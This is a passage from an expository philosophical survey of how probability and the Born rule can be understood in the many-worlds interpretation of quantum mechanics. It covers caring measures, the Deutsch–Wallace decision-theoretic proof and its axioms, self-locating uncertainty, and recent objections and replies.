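An agent might start by caring equally about all the successors, since they are equally real. Greaves calls this view Egalitarianism. It requires a definite number of branches, which doesn't exist, but it still shows why a premise matters in the argument by the physicist David Deutsch and Wallace that rational agents must weight their successors by the Born rule.

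The premise is measurement neutrality. It requires an agent to be indifferent between two bets that measure the same quantity on the same state and pay the same for each result, however the measuring devices work. Suppose that one device measures the electron's spin directly. A second device first couples the electron to another system with three distinguishable states, which produces

√(1/3) |up⟩ |y₁⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩ |y₂⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩ |y₃⟩

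The device then reads the other system and counts y₁ as up and y₂ or y₃ as down. Both devices measure spin correctly.

Deutsch's argument starts with the second device. Its three terms have equal weights, so by symmetry each should receive a third of the agent's care, and down receives 2/3 in total. By measurement neutrality, down must also receive 2/3 when the agent uses the direct device. Egalitarians can accept everything except this last step. On the simplest description, the direct device produces two successors and the second device produces three. If the agent cares equally about each successor, R is worth 4.5 on the direct device and 3 on the second, so the agent takes R on the direct device but S on the second.

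For an agent that is uncertain about a single result, measurement neutrality looks obvious, because nobody cares how a device works as long as it works. On the fission reading, the two devices seem to produce different populations of successors. Greaves concedes that the number of successors, and the proportion who get the prize, do not at first seem unreasonable things to care about, unlike the colour of a component hidden inside the device. Measurement neutrality may therefore be easier to defend for someone who accepts uncertainty, but Greaves points out that this is only a reason to wish that uncertainty were available. Wallace proposed replacing the premise with the principle that results of equal weight deserve equal probability. Greaves finds it hard to see what would support this principle apart from the Born rule itself.

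Greaves instead argues largely by elimination. Other simple rules fail for much the same reason as Egalitarianism. One such rule makes care proportional to the square of a branch's weight. For the spin, the squares are 1/9 for up and 4/9 for down, so up gets 1/5 of the care. If a finer description divides the down-branch into two branches of weight 1/3, there are three squares of 1/9 each, and up gets 1/3. R is then worth 1.8 on the first description and 3 on the second. If S paid 2.5, the agent would choose S on the first description and R on the second, even though both describe the same physical state.

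An agent could avoid this by ranking all possible quantum states one by one, without a general rule. The philosopher Adam Elga pointed out that such a ranking can be consistent. Greaves answers that arbitrary rankings of ordinary lotteries can be consistent too, but that decision theorists already reject many of them as irrational.

Elimination does not explain why weight should matter at all, and Greaves is prepared to accept the Born rule as more or less basic. She compares it to self-interest. If a person is just a series of suitably related stages, one can ask why a present stage should care about later ones. The only further answer seems to be the evolutionary one that stages that didn't look after their futures have left few successors. Likewise, agents that ignored weight have tended to die out in high-weight branches. This explains how caring about weight arose, but it cannot persuade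 someone who doubts that weight matters, since they have no special interest in what happens in high-weight branches.

Schwarz finds it absurd to treat the link between weight and rational belief as a basic norm, and thinks the same of the usual link between chance and belief. The comparison with chance helps Greaves to some extent, because people who believe in irreducible chances have no agreed explanation of why a chance of 2/3 should guide their bets either. It would be a double standard to demand one only from believers in many worlds. But believers in irreducible chances can at least say that the result with the higher chance is more likely to be the one that happens, whereas on the fission reading both results happen.

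### Can care explain the evidence for quantum theory?

An agent needs a reason to believe in branching before it needs to adjust its goals. Physicists accept quantum theory largely because the frequencies they observe match the Born rule. If every sequence of results occurs, it is unclear why any particular sequence should count as evidence. Greaves calls this the epistemic problem and calls the question of how to act the practical problem. A theory of chance would face both problems if it listed the possible results without giving their chances.

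Suppose an observer measures the spin ten times. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of results, 252 contain five ups and 120 contain three, but the sequences with three ups have a combined weight of 0.26, compared with 0.14 for those with five. An observer who expected a typical sequence would expect about half the results to be up if every sequence counted equally, and about a third if each counted in proportion to its weight.

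Peter Lewis argues that probabilities can confirm the many-worlds theory only if the agent can use them before the measurement. Jenann Ismael's *Replies to Peter Lewis "Uncertainty and Probability for Branching Selves"*, written for a conference session in 2005, concedes, contrary to Ismael's earlier claim, that there is no uncertainty beforehand. Ismael instead treats the Born probabilities as degrees of surprise for observers looking back from their own branches, and notes that theories of evolution and continental drift are also confirmed by events that have already happened. In Ismael's view, large departures from the Born rule occur only in a vanishingly small set of branches. However, the set is small only when branches are measured by weight, and Ismael acknowledges that this choice of measure still needs justification.

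*Everett and evidence* (Greaves and Myrvold, 2008) offers an account of confirmation for people who do not yet know whether the world branches. As March (2023) explains in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, the agent has a single "quasi-credence" function that covers both its beliefs and its care. Given a theory, the agent's quasi-credence in an event is p if the theory either assigns the event a chance of p or implies that it occurs on branches with total weight p. The agent updates on its observations by the usual rule of conditional probability.

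For example, suppose an agent starts with equal quasi-credence in two branching theories, one that assigns "up" a weight of 1/3 and another that assigns it 1/2. After three ups in ten measurements, its quasi-credence in the 1/3 theory rises to 0.69. After 33 ups in a hundred, it is about 0.997. The numbers would be the same if one or both theories assigned chances instead of branch weights.

It is less clear why care should influence belief. Greaves adapts a betting argument. Before a measurement, the agent bets at odds set by its caring measure, and afterwards at odds set by its updated beliefs. If it updates its beliefs by any rule other than the standard one, an opponent can offer a series of bets that leaves every successor with a loss. Greaves admits that the argument doesn't work against an agent that regards the result as irrelevant and doesn't change its beliefs at all. This is a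 serious gap, because someone who thinks "of course one of my successors would see this" is likely to do exactly that.

The philosopher David Albert complains that betting, on this account, is only about payoffs in the branches one cares about, and has nothing to do with guessing what will happen. Dawid and Thébault (2014), in *Against the empirical viability of the Deutsch–Wallace–Everett approach to quantum mechanics*, discuss this complaint but set it aside to make a different one. They imagine that physicists find a radioactive isotope whose decays clearly violate the Born rule. The data could not refute Deutsch and Wallace's argument about rational betting, which doesn't rely on data, or the many-worlds theory, since every pattern of decays occurs in some branch. To show that a rule for rational betting is not yet a prediction, they offer a parody theory in which an afterlife has a one-in-a-million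 chance of existing and anyone who bet on it receives a million pounds there. It may be rational to take the bet, but finding no afterlife would not show that the theory was wrong.

Deutsch and Wallace could add the principle that bets must respect the observed frequencies, but Dawid and Thébault argue that the frequencies would then already determine how to bet, making the decision-theoretic argument redundant. They accept that Greaves and Myrvold's account can be tested, but object that it merely takes its weights from the data and could have fitted any other statistics by changing the weights while describing the branches in the same way. This objection is too harsh if the weights are those of quantum theory, because the amplitudes that give the weights also determine interference. The account adds the claim that these weights should guide belief and care.

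James Read replied in 2018 that observers who see the wrong frequencies would lose confidence in the many-worlds theory, so the betting argument would no longer apply to them. Read still accepted much of the charge that the argument is redundant, since it seemed to matter only to someone who believed the theory without any statistical evidence. March thinks both sides have misstated the argument's conclusion, which is that the probability of a result, conditional on the many-worlds theory and a particular quantum state, should equal the result's weight. An agent can accept this and still lower its confidence in the theory when the isotope's decays don't match the theory's predictions.

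March also rejects the charge that Deutsch and Wallace's argument is redundant. Observed frequencies can tell people how to bet, but they cannot support the many-worlds theory unless something connects the theory to those frequencies. The theory's equations do not specify which numbers should guide belief, so one could, in Greaves's example, weight branches by the number of socks they contain. Deutsch and Wallace's argument is meant to establish the connection, and to cover experiments nobody has yet performed.

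March grants that a version of the theory with the Born rule as an extra postulate would be coherent and would not need the argument. The fission reading, as Greaves defends it, is close to this version. Supporters of the fission reading can use observed frequencies as evidence, but they must first accept that people should care about their successors in proportion to branch weight, and they cannot rely on measurement neutrality to prove this.

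## Uncertainty about which future is one's own

On the fission reading, an agent that knows it will branch has nothing to be uncertain about, so it needs a separate principle for how much to care about each successor. On the subjective-uncertainty reading, the agent can still be uncertain about what it will see. It could then treat "I get the prize" as it did in the single-outcome model, as something that either will or won't happen to it, and weigh the prize by its probability. But the agent has several futures in the many-worlds model, so anyone who defends this reading has to explain what "my future" refers to and what exactly the agent doesn't know about it.

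### Two persons in one body

One answer starts from David Lewis's idea that two overlapping persons are already present before the split. Lewis gave them a single, plural wish, but Saunders and Wallace, in *Branching and Uncertainty* (2008), allow each person her own. Saunders and Wallace attribute thoughts to persons at a time instead of to stages, so one event in a shared brain counts as two thoughts. When the agent wonders "Will I see up?", one person is asking about a future that contains up and the other about a future that contains down. Neither can work out which person she is, because they share a brain and memories until the measurement.

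"My future" then refers to the future of whichever person is thinking, and "I get the prize" is an ordinary wish. If the agent takes bet R, which pays 9 for up and nothing for down, only the up-person's wish comes true. Saunders and Wallace argue that most of what people ordinarily say about chance and the future is true under these rules, even if the world branches.

Tappenden (2007), in *Saunders and Wallace on Everett and Lewis*, objects that Saunders and Wallace confuse who makes an utterance with what its words refer to. When a speaker, René, says "That apple is green", his words refer to one apple because part of that apple's history is in front of him as he speaks. "I" works similarly, because the sound comes from a body that belongs to one person. Tappenden then imagines an observer, Hydra, about to split into HydraUP and HydraDOWN. Hydra's words come from a body that belongs equally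 to both, so nothing ties one "I" to HydraUP and the other to HydraDOWN. Tappenden therefore considers the sentence "I am either HydraUP or HydraDOWN, but I don't know which" unintelligible rather than an expression of ignorance, like "That is green" when nothing settles what "that" refers to.

The obvious reply is that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and that both persons are speaking. Tappenden calls this a substantive assumption that Saunders and Wallace haven't defended. They might defend it by appealing to charity, the principle that we should prefer an interpretation that makes sense of what people say. If the world branches constantly, nobody's "I" would ever refer to anyone without such a rule. But Tappenden points out that Ted Sider's stage theory also makes sense of what people say. On that theory, a person is a momentary stage that stands in the relation "will be" to later stages.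 Hydra is a single speaker who will be someone seeing up and will also be someone seeing down. "I" refers to her without difficulty, but she has nothing to be uncertain about.

In the revised version of the paper, Tappenden (2008) concludes only that the assumption is questionable and needs further argument. This weaker claim is hard to dispute, but Saunders and Wallace could still adopt their rule as a convention. The more serious difficulty is that a convention about "I" can make a sentence about ignorance true without giving the agent anything to find out. Before the measurement, the two persons have the same evidence and place the same bet by the same movement of the same hand, and no evidence could favour an answer for one of them but not for the other.

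### An open future without divided persons

In *Branching with Uncertain Semantics*, Belnap and Müller agree that branching is compatible with uncertainty, but they object that Saunders and Wallace promise semantic rules that they never state. They recommend rules that logicians had already developed for Aristotle's question of whether it is true today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow.

These rules use a tree of moments, in which each moment has one past but may have many futures. A history is a complete path through the tree. A simple model of the spin measurement has three moments, called ready, up and down, and two histories, one from ready to up and one from ready to down. At the ready moment, "The result will be up" is true relative to one history and false relative to the other, so an up result is possible but not settled. Belnap and Müller call a situation objectively uncertain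 if it has several possible outcomes, no two of which can occur together. This kind of uncertainty doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind.

In this account, a person remains one individual while their possible life histories branch. Belnap and Müller count the sentence "Al Gore might have won the 2000 US presidential election" as true if, at some point in Gore's past, a history in which he went on to win was still possible. "My future" would accordingly refer to all the histories that pass through the agent's present moment.

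Belnap and Müller deliberately leave the treatment of persons, and of the word "I", for later, so their account is more useful for "The drought will break" than for "I get the prize". Even for the drought, it is unclear how to assign a probability. Wilson (2012), in *Everettian quantum mechanics without branching time*, points out that a probability must be assigned to a proposition. In branching-time semantics, "The result will be up" has no truth value until someone specifies a history, so there is no complete proposition to which the agent could assign 1/3.

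David Lewis had a blunter objection, which Tappenden quotes in a later paper. If one future with a sea battle and one without are equally mine, Lewis wrote, "it is nonsense to wonder which way it will be". This applies especially to the many-worlds model, where every history in the tree is real and the agent knows it.

### Worlds that never share a past

Wilson himself proposes that the worlds diverge, meaning that their early parts are exactly alike but distinct, whereas overlapping worlds would share those parts. Each person then exists in only one world, so nobody splits in the spin measurement. Many exactly similar observers prepare the experiment, each in a separate world, and some see up while the others see down.

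Wilson argues that the mathematics can be read as describing either overlapping or separate worlds, even though the quantum state before the measurement has only one term for the observer. Physicists can describe a history as a list of operators, each representing a property of the system at one time. Two histories might differ only in their last entry. If the shared entries stand for particular events, both histories contain those same events and the worlds overlap. If they stand for types of event, each history can contain its own instances, as two copies of a novel each have their own first chapter. Simon Saunders earlier assumed overlap but now agrees that quantum theory doesn't require it.

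*Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Wilson 2013) adds several metaphysical principles. The most important is Individualism, which treats each world in the quantum state as a complete way things could have been, so the other worlds contain what might have happened instead. Most philosophers assume the opposite view, Collectivism, which treats all the worlds together as one way things could have been. Wilson also takes "actual" to refer to the speaker's own world, as "here" refers to the speaker's location. A proposition is a set of worlds and is true in each world in the set. An agent that wonders whether it will see up is therefore wondering whether its own world is one where the result is up.

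On this view, "my future" means the rest of the one world that the agent inhabits. The goal "I get the prize" stays the same, and so does the way an agent feels about losing. On the fission reading, a loser who took bet R got nothing so that another successor could have 9. In diverging worlds, the loser was never going to be the winner, because the two lived in separate worlds from the start. They made the same gamble, and one of them was unlucky.

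Wilson defends divergence and Individualism on the grounds that nothing rules them out and that they make sense of objective probability, which overlap and Collectivism don't. Wilson doesn't claim that the physics supports them. An agent that is trying to find out what its goals now mean may find this uncomfortable, because it would be choosing its metaphysics partly to keep those goals. The choice also doesn't determine any probabilities. Worlds are no easier to count than branches, so the agent cannot set its confidence in "up" by working out what fraction of its duplicates see up. Wilson relies on Wallace's decision-theoretic argument to connect probabilities with weights, and uses the metaphysics to support one of that argument's premises.

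### Waking up before looking

A less demanding approach places the uncertainty after the split. Lev Vaidman introduced it in *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron* with a story about a neutron that can think. The neutron takes a sleeping pill, passes through a device that sends it along two paths at once, and wakes up inside a detector at the end of each path. Before it opens its eyes, the neutron in either detector doesn't know which detector it is in. This is ordinary ignorance of a fact, and the neutron can assign each detector a probability equal to the weight of the path leading there.

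Suppose that the observer sleeps through the spin measurement and that a machine moves the sleeper to one room if the result is up and to another if it is down. The rooms look the same inside. After waking, each successor can wonder "Am I in the up-room?", and the question has a definite answer. They may know the entire quantum state and still not know this, just as someone with a perfect map may not know where on it they are. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. It arises after the split, so it doesn't require overlapping persons or duplicate pasts.

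*Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Sebens and Carroll, 2014) argues that this uncertainty arises even without a sleeping pill. A measuring device at room temperature decoheres in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a brain takes tens of milliseconds to process a thought, so every observer has a brief period after the branches separate when the result hasn't registered. The observer may be unable to think anything in that time, but can work out afterwards what it would have been rational to believe.

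Their argument depends on when an observer splits. Just after the device has measured the spin, we can write the state in two ways:

|observer ready⟩ (√(1/3) |up⟩ |device: up⟩ + √(2/3) |down⟩ |device: down⟩)

√(1/3) |observer ready⟩ |up⟩ |device: up⟩ + √(2/3) |observer ready⟩ |down⟩ |device: down⟩

The two lines are mathematically identical. The upper line can be read as describing one observer facing a device that has branched, and the lower line as describing two observers in identical states. Sebens and Carroll prefer the second picture because the first makes branching depend on how one divides the world into parts. They accept the consequence that events in the Andromeda galaxy are constantly splitting people on Earth. Wallace prefers a version of the first picture, in which the observer hasn't split yet and so can't wonder which successor they are. This disagreement doesn't affect the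 sleeper in the two rooms, whose successors are already in different physical states when they wake up.

Sebens and Carroll argue that successors should not simply assign equal probability to each branch they might be in, even though they cannot tell themselves apart. In their example, Alice's device measures a spin with equal weights for up and down, but she hasn't looked at the result. If the result is up, Bob then measures a second particle, which divides the up-branch in two. If Alice counted branches, she would give down a probability of 1/2 before Bob's measurement and 1/3 after it, although nothing has happened to her or her device.

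They propose instead that an observer's confidence about where they are shouldn't depend on changes that happen purely in their surroundings. Suppose that one device shows a heart or a diamond depending on the result, and another shows a club or a spade. With equal weights, the state is

√(1/2) |heart⟩ |club⟩ + √(1/2) |diamond⟩ |spade⟩

Rewiring the second device so that it shows the opposite symbols gives

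√(1/2) |heart⟩ |spade⟩ + √(1/2) |diamond⟩ |club⟩

For someone asking about the first device, the second is part of the surroundings, so the heart has the same probability in both states. By the same reasoning, the same is true of the spade. The spade accompanies the diamond in the original state and the heart in the rewired one, so the diamond and the heart must be equally probable. For the spin with weights 1/3 and 2/3, the surroundings can divide the state into three equal terms, as in Deutsch's argument. Up then has a probability of 1/3, and it must have had the same probability before the division, since only the surroundings changed.

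McQueen and Vaidman (2018), in *In defence of the self-location uncertainty account of probability*, postulate the link between weights and self-location and also offer a proof of it from principles of symmetry and locality. Others doubt that anyone is rationally required to accept such principles. In *Questioning Self-Location*, written for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Emily Adlam argues that there is often no rationally compelling way to assign probabilities to one's own location. For instance, someone who sees no reason to ignore the surroundings could assign probabilities by counting branches after Bob's measurement, and accept the odd change in those probabilities.

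### Does this uncertainty come too late?

An agent has to choose between R and S before the measurement splits it. The philosopher David Albert objects that uncertainty which begins only afterwards comes too late to guide this choice. Sebens and Carroll concede that an agent who knows the quantum state has nothing to be uncertain about beforehand, but argue that the later probabilities still yield rules for the earlier decision.

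Vaidman replies that all the successors have the same beliefs when they wake up, so the agent can use their shared probability as the probability of the result. McQueen and Vaidman say the agent does this out of concern for its descendants. In the bet, both successors think before they look that up has a probability of 1/3, so each would value R at 3 and S, which pays 4 either way, at 4. Both would therefore want the agent to have chosen S, and an agent that wants to act for their sake can do so.

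A weak point in this reply is that the successors agree only until they look. After that, the up-successor wishes that the agent had chosen R. The agent therefore has to give more weight to a preference its successors hold briefly, out of ignorance, than to the conflicting preferences they hold for the rest of their lives. In the single-outcome model, the agent has a good reason to follow the uninformed preference, because it is uninformed too. With branching, however, the agent knows everything about both successors, and whichever one it favours, it is deciding how to treat two people, much as it would with a caring measure.

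*Probability, Self-Location, and Quantum Branching* (2022) argues that self-locating probabilities also typically violate reflection, the principle that people's present confidence in a claim should match the confidence they expect to have later. Before the split, the agent is certain that one successor will see up and another will see down. It also expects that, after the split, it will have a confidence of only 1/3 in "I am in the up-branch", without having forgotten anything. One can defend this by saying that the later question didn't exist before the split, but anyone who does so concedes that the agent had no such question to answer when it placed the bet.

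### Does probability require something to select a branch?

Adlam and Barandes argue in *Against Many Worlds* (2026) that no version of the many-worlds interpretation can account for the Born rule. They compare the branches to a jar of 100 marbles, of which 43 are red. The fraction of red marbles is 43%, but it becomes a probability only if somebody picks a marble at random. In the many-worlds model, all the branches occur and nothing picks one. Branch weights are never negative and add up to one, but the same is true of the fractions of a table's mass in its various parts, and nobody thinks those are probabilities.

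Adlam and Barandes use a similar comparison against appeals to symmetry like that of Sebens and Carroll. A dartboard looks the same after a rotation, but this tells us where a dart is likely to land only if the way people throw has the same symmetry. The branches are like a board at which nobody throws. Adlam and Barandes add that one can't assume every observer goes through a period of uncertainty. In some branches of tiny weight, an observer's brain will by a fluke be confident about the result before seeing it, and one can't dismiss these branches as improbable without first having an account of probability.

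They also think defenders can't simply add the Born rule to the theory as a further axiom. Branches, devices and observers are patterns that emerge from the quantum state, not basic ingredients of the theory. Adding an axiom about their probabilities would be like deriving the existence of chairs from chemistry and then stipulating that the chairs are yellow. An axiom about what people should believe wouldn't work either, because a sceptic could decline to follow it, and rival scientists could support any theory they liked with axioms of their own.

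In *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, Baxter (2026) defends the axiom. Baxter agrees that a measure over things that all exist isn't automatically a probability and that the Born rule has to be a postulate, but assigns the probabilities to which record a later observer has, rather than to whether that record exists. With collapse, this distinction makes no difference, because three claims are always true or false together: a record of up exists, the observer's own record says up, and the observer was going to record up. In the many-worlds model, records of both results exist, but each later observer still has only one of them.

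For the spin measurement, let O(up) be the later observer who has recorded up, and O(down) the one who has recorded down. Baxter's variable X_E for the many-worlds (Everettian) case assigns to each of these observers the result in their record:

X_E(O(up)) = up, X_E(O(down)) = down

For the collapse case, let G(up) and G(down) be the two possible states of the whole world after the measurement. The variable X_C assigns to each the one result that it contains:

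X_C(G(up)) = up, X_C(G(down)) = down

The domains differ. X_E is defined on a set of observers who will all exist, and X_C on a set of possible worlds of which only one will become real. But the variables have the same possible values, and the theories assign them the same distribution:

Pr(X_E = up) = Pr(X_C = up) = 1/3

In both theories this last line is a postulate. Baxter argues that selection doesn't help explain it, because a process that selects one result could follow any probabilities.

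Baxter uses a card game to illustrate the difference between a result existing and that result being one's own. A dealer shuffles the four aces and deals one to each of four players. Some player is certain to get the ace of spades, but each has only a 1/4 chance of getting it. The analogy is imperfect because the players are four different people before the deal, while the observers after branching all continue one earlier person. Baxter acknowledges this but argues that it does not matter, because the probability of getting a card comes from the rule for dealing and not from the players being separate people.

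English has no good way to express such a probability. "I will record up with probability 1/3" suggests a single future person and raises the question of which one. Baxter proposes a new pronoun, "we-I", which a speaker can use to refer separately to each of their later continuations. "We-I will record up with probability 1/3" means that X_E has the value up with probability 1/3. The pronoun does not imply a group mind or several hidden persons before the measurement.

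The philosopher Jeffrey Barrett posed a dilemma for views of this kind. If both later observers are my future selves, I am certain to see up and certain to see down, so each result should have probability one. If neither is identical to me, I will see neither result, so each should have probability zero. Barrett avoids the dilemma by adding threads that run through the branches without dividing, so that each observer follows just one. Baxter replies that probability one belongs to the claim that some continuation records up, which is different from the claim that X_E has the value up. As for probability zero, a later observer can continue an earlier one without being identical to them. That observer has the same memories and the same causal links to the past as someone who sees up after a collapse, and Baxter sees no reason why the existence of another observer elsewhere should break this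 connection.

Baxter also responds to the example of the yellow chairs. A chair has a mass that follows from the underlying physics, even though it is vague which particles belong to the chair. A record's weight likewise follows from the quantum state. The postulate interprets this existing quantity and doesn't give the record a new physical property.

Adlam and Barandes also claim that only very rare branches show the regularities that the Born rule predicts. Baxter's position is stronger here, because calling them rare assumes that each sequence of results counts equally. In a hundred spin measurements, each with a weight of 0.9 on up, fewer than one in a trillion of the possible sequences contain between 85 and 95 ups. But those sequences have a combined weight of about 0.94, so together they are very probable under Baxter's postulate. Adlam and Barandes can reject the postulate, but they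 can't use the number of sequences as independent evidence against it.

It is harder to accept that Baxter's probabilities describe uncertainty the agent has before the measurement. With collapse, the agent knows which result each possible world contains but not which world will be real. In the many-worlds model, it knows which result each later observer records and that all of these observers will be real. Baxter would reply that this comparison assumes probability must concern alternatives of which only one becomes real. That reply is fair, but it means that a probability of 1/3 no longer implies there is something the agent doesn't know.

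Tappenden (2019), in *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate*, accepts much the same consequence. Tappenden now defends a postulate like Baxter's and claims that splitting observers can be uncertain after all. Normally, if a reliable witness from the future reports that a coin landed heads, one should disregard the chances and stop giving heads a probability of 1/2. A witness to all the branches could report only that up occurs with weight 1/3 and down with weight 2/3, which the agent knew already. Tappenden takes this to show that the link between objective probability and belief is simpler in a branching world. The example also shows that this kind of uncertainty, unlike the ordinary kind, would remain even with more information.

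### Which readings keep "I get the prize"

The proposals differ most in what they do to the goal before the measurement, when the agent has to act on it.

| Reading | What "my future" refers to | "I get the prize" before the measurement | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The future of one of the persons who share a body now | Keeps its old form | Each person's "I" refers to that person alone, although their thoughts and bodies are the same |
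| Branching time | Every history through the present moment | True or false only relative to a history | Claims about the future have no truth value by themselves |
| Divergence | The rest of the one world the agent is in | Keeps its old form | Worlds have separate but identical pasts, and each is an alternative possibility |
| Uncertainty after the split | The branch a successor is already in | Becomes a wish on behalf of successors | The successors exist before they know the result, and the agent cares about them |
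| Baxter's postulate | The records of all later continuations | Becomes "we-I get the prize", with a probability | The Born rule is a basic law about the records of later observers |

Only overlap and divergence let the agent keep its goal as it was. Divergence does so more convincingly, because a diverging agent has just one future and can be ignorant of a fact about itself. But divergence also implies that what looked like one person preparing an experiment was already a great many people, each in a separate world, and no experiment could test this. Overlap requires fewer bodies and brains, but it is doubtful whether the people sharing them have anything to be uncertain about.

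An agent that can't accept either assumption can still use the Born weights in its decisions and choose S. An agent that accepts overlap or divergence doesn't have to use those weights. It could believe that it has exactly one future, think up and down equally likely, and choose R.

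## The Deutsch–Wallace argument for weighting successors by the Born rule

An agent that expects to branch can think of itself as having one future or several. Neither view requires it to use the Born weights, but Deutsch and Wallace argue that rationality does. They start from conditions on preferences that don't involve probability, and argue that an agent that meets them must rank its bets by branch weight. They don't try to show that the agent will probably see down. Their argument would also give the translation map the rule it lacked for combining the utilities of several successors.

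### From Deutsch's games to Wallace's proof

In *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, Deutsch (1999) considers a player whose payoff depends on the result of a quantum measurement. The value of the game is the fixed payoff that the player would find exactly as good as playing. If the result is certain, the value is the payoff. His central step is to find the value when two results have equal weights.

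Suppose a game pays 9 for up and 0 for down, each with weight 1/2, and call its value V. Deutsch assumes that payoffs add up, so subtracting 9 from both payoffs gives a reduced game that pays 0 for up and −9 for down and is worth V − 9. He also assumes that a game is worth as much to one side as it costs the other. The banker who funds the original game receives −9 for up and 0 for down, so the banker's game is worth −V. The reduced game and the banker's game differ only in which result brings the loss of 9. Because the results have equal weights, Deutsch gives both games the same value, so V − 9 = −V and V is 4.5.

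Deutsch extends this result to any number of equal branches. For unequal rational weights, an auxiliary system divides the heavier branch into equal parts, as in the second measuring device above. Irrational weights can be bounded above and below by rational ones. For example, a game with a weight of 1/√2 on the better result is worth at least as much as one with a weight of 0.70 and at most as much as one with a weight of 0.71.

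Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, objected that this derivation contains hidden probabilistic assumptions. Wallace (2002), in *Everettian Rationality*, replied that the step they questioned is sound if a measurement is an ordinary physical process, because the same process can then count as two differently described games. Wallace conceded that Deutsch's decision theory already implies that a player acts on some set of probabilities, so the result's new contribution is to identify those probabilities. Wallace also found that Deutsch had tacitly assumed measurement neutrality, the principle that it doesn't matter how a device carries out a given measurement. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) again traces the result to unstated assumptions, including the assumption that an outcome's probability doesn't depend on what else the device measures.

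Wallace's *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* (2005) weakened the assumptions about rational choice and argued that the Born rule holds on both the fission and the subjective-uncertainty readings. Wallace gave the most complete version of the argument in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009), which appeared as a book chapter in 2010. It derives measurement neutrality, which earlier versions assumed, from ten axioms.

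### Acts, rewards and branches

The agent in Wallace's proof believes the many-worlds model and knows the quantum state of its own branch. Preparing an electron, measuring its spin and paying out on the result are all physical processes, so a whole bet is one change in the quantum state. Wallace represents this change by a unitary transformation, the kind of change the Schrödinger equation produces. It is linear and keeps the total weight at one. An act is a unitary transformation that the agent can choose, so an agent deciding between R and S is choosing between two transformations of the same starting state.

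Some unitary transformations are not acts. For example, an agent inside one branch cannot make separated branches merge again. But Wallace includes acts that the agent will probably never have the chance to perform, since people have preferences even between jobs that nobody will offer them.

After an act, each branch is in some macrostate, a set of quantum states whose differences are too fine for the agent to care about. Wallace groups macrostates into rewards, so that the agent cares only about which reward a branch contains. For example, someone who receives a million dollars doesn't care what colour the cheque is, so a branch with a blue cheque and one with a green cheque contain the same reward. Each successor gets the reward in its own branch.

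The weight of a reward is the combined weight of all the branches that contain it. If the starting state is ψ and the act is U, the weight of reward r is

w(r) = ‖Πᵣ Uψ‖²

Here Uψ is the final state, Πᵣ picks out the part of it in which the reward is r, and the double bars stand for the length of that part. For bet R, the reward 9 has weight 1/3 and the reward 0 has weight 2/3.

### The axioms

Four of the axioms, which Wallace calls richness axioms, concern the acts that are available.

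| Richness axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Reward availability | From any macrostate, the agent can choose an act that gives all its successors any given reward. If there are several branches, it can choose a different reward for each. |
| Branching availability | For any positive numbers that add up to one, some act splits the agent's branch into branches with those shares of its weight, without changing the reward. |
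| Erasure | For any two states with the same reward, there are two acts, one for each state, that lead to exactly the same final state and keep the reward. |
| Problem continuity | If an act is available, so is every act that differs from it by a small enough amount. |

The first two axioms are plausible because people can hand over cash and can prepare electrons with any weights they like. Erasure is less obvious. Wallace imagines an agent that collects its payment and then throws away the electron without recording the result. Reaching exactly the same final state from two different starting points would take a carefully matched pair of erasures. But the agent has too little control over microscopic details to know which erasure it is performing, so Wallace counts them all as available if any are. The axiom compares the final states of two alternative acts, of which the agent performs at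 most one, so it doesn't allow a single act to merge two branches.

The other six are rationality axioms, which constrain the agent's preferences.

| Rationality axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ordering | For any two available acts, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Preference and indifference are both transitive. |
| Diachronic consistency | Suppose two plans are available after some act. If every successor finds the first plan at least as good in its own branch, the agent finds it at least as good beforehand. If at least one successor in a branch that matters to the agent also strictly prefers it, so does the agent. |
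| Microstate indifference | The agent doesn't care which exact quantum state it is in within a macrostate. |
| Branching indifference | If an act leaves all successors with the reward that the agent already has, the agent is indifferent between performing the act and doing nothing. |
| State supervenience | Preferences depend only on the final physical states. If U and V lead from ψ to the same two states as U′ and V′ do from ψ′, the agent prefers U to V at ψ exactly when it prefers U′ to V′ at ψ′. |
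| Solution continuity | If the agent prefers one act to another, it still does so after any small enough change to either. |

Ordering rules out more than cyclic preferences. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) points out that it also excludes an agent that cannot compare two acts. Wallace thinks that acting on a coherent set of preferences requires both ordering and diachronic consistency. Decisions take time to carry out, and an agent in a branching world splits constantly, so it could get nothing done if its successors generally wanted to undo its plans.

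Wallace bases his defense of branching indifference and the two continuity axioms on what an agent can physically do. Branching never stops and there is no definite number of branches, so an agent that cared about branching for its own sake could not act on that preference. Critics reply that several of these axioms restrict what an agent may want as well as how it reasons.

### Equal weights

Suppose that up and down each have weight 1/2. Act A gives a reward if the result is up, and act B gives the same reward if the result is down. The final states are

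A: √(1/2) |up⟩ |reward⟩ + √(1/2) |down⟩ |no reward⟩

B: √(1/2) |up⟩ |no reward⟩ + √(1/2) |down⟩ |reward⟩

These are different physical states, because the successor with the reward has a record of up in one and a record of down in the other. By the erasure axiom, the rewarded successor can replace its record with a neutral state |0⟩, whichever act came first, and the unrewarded successor can replace its record with another neutral state |0′⟩. Both acts then lead to

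√(1/2) |0⟩ |reward⟩ + √(1/2) |0′⟩ |no reward⟩

The agent's indifference between A and B now follows in four steps:

1. Erasing the record doesn't change anybody's reward, so by branching indifference each successor is indifferent between erasing and doing nothing.
2. By diachronic consistency, the agent is therefore indifferent between A and A followed by erasure, and between B and B followed by erasure.
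3. A followed by erasure and B followed by erasure produce the same physical state, so by state supervenience the agent is indifferent between them.
4. By ordering, indifference is transitive, so the agent is indifferent between A and B.

Branching indifference has to cover erasure because throwing away an electron may itself cause branching. The argument also works if the two amplitudes have different signs or complex phases, since the successors can erase those too.

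The third step fails if the weights are unequal. If up had weight 1/3 and down 2/3, the reward would have weight 1/3 after A and 2/3 after B. Erasure removes the labels "up" and "down" but doesn't change the weights, so the final states would still differ and state supervenience wouldn't apply.

### Weights of 2/3 and 1/3

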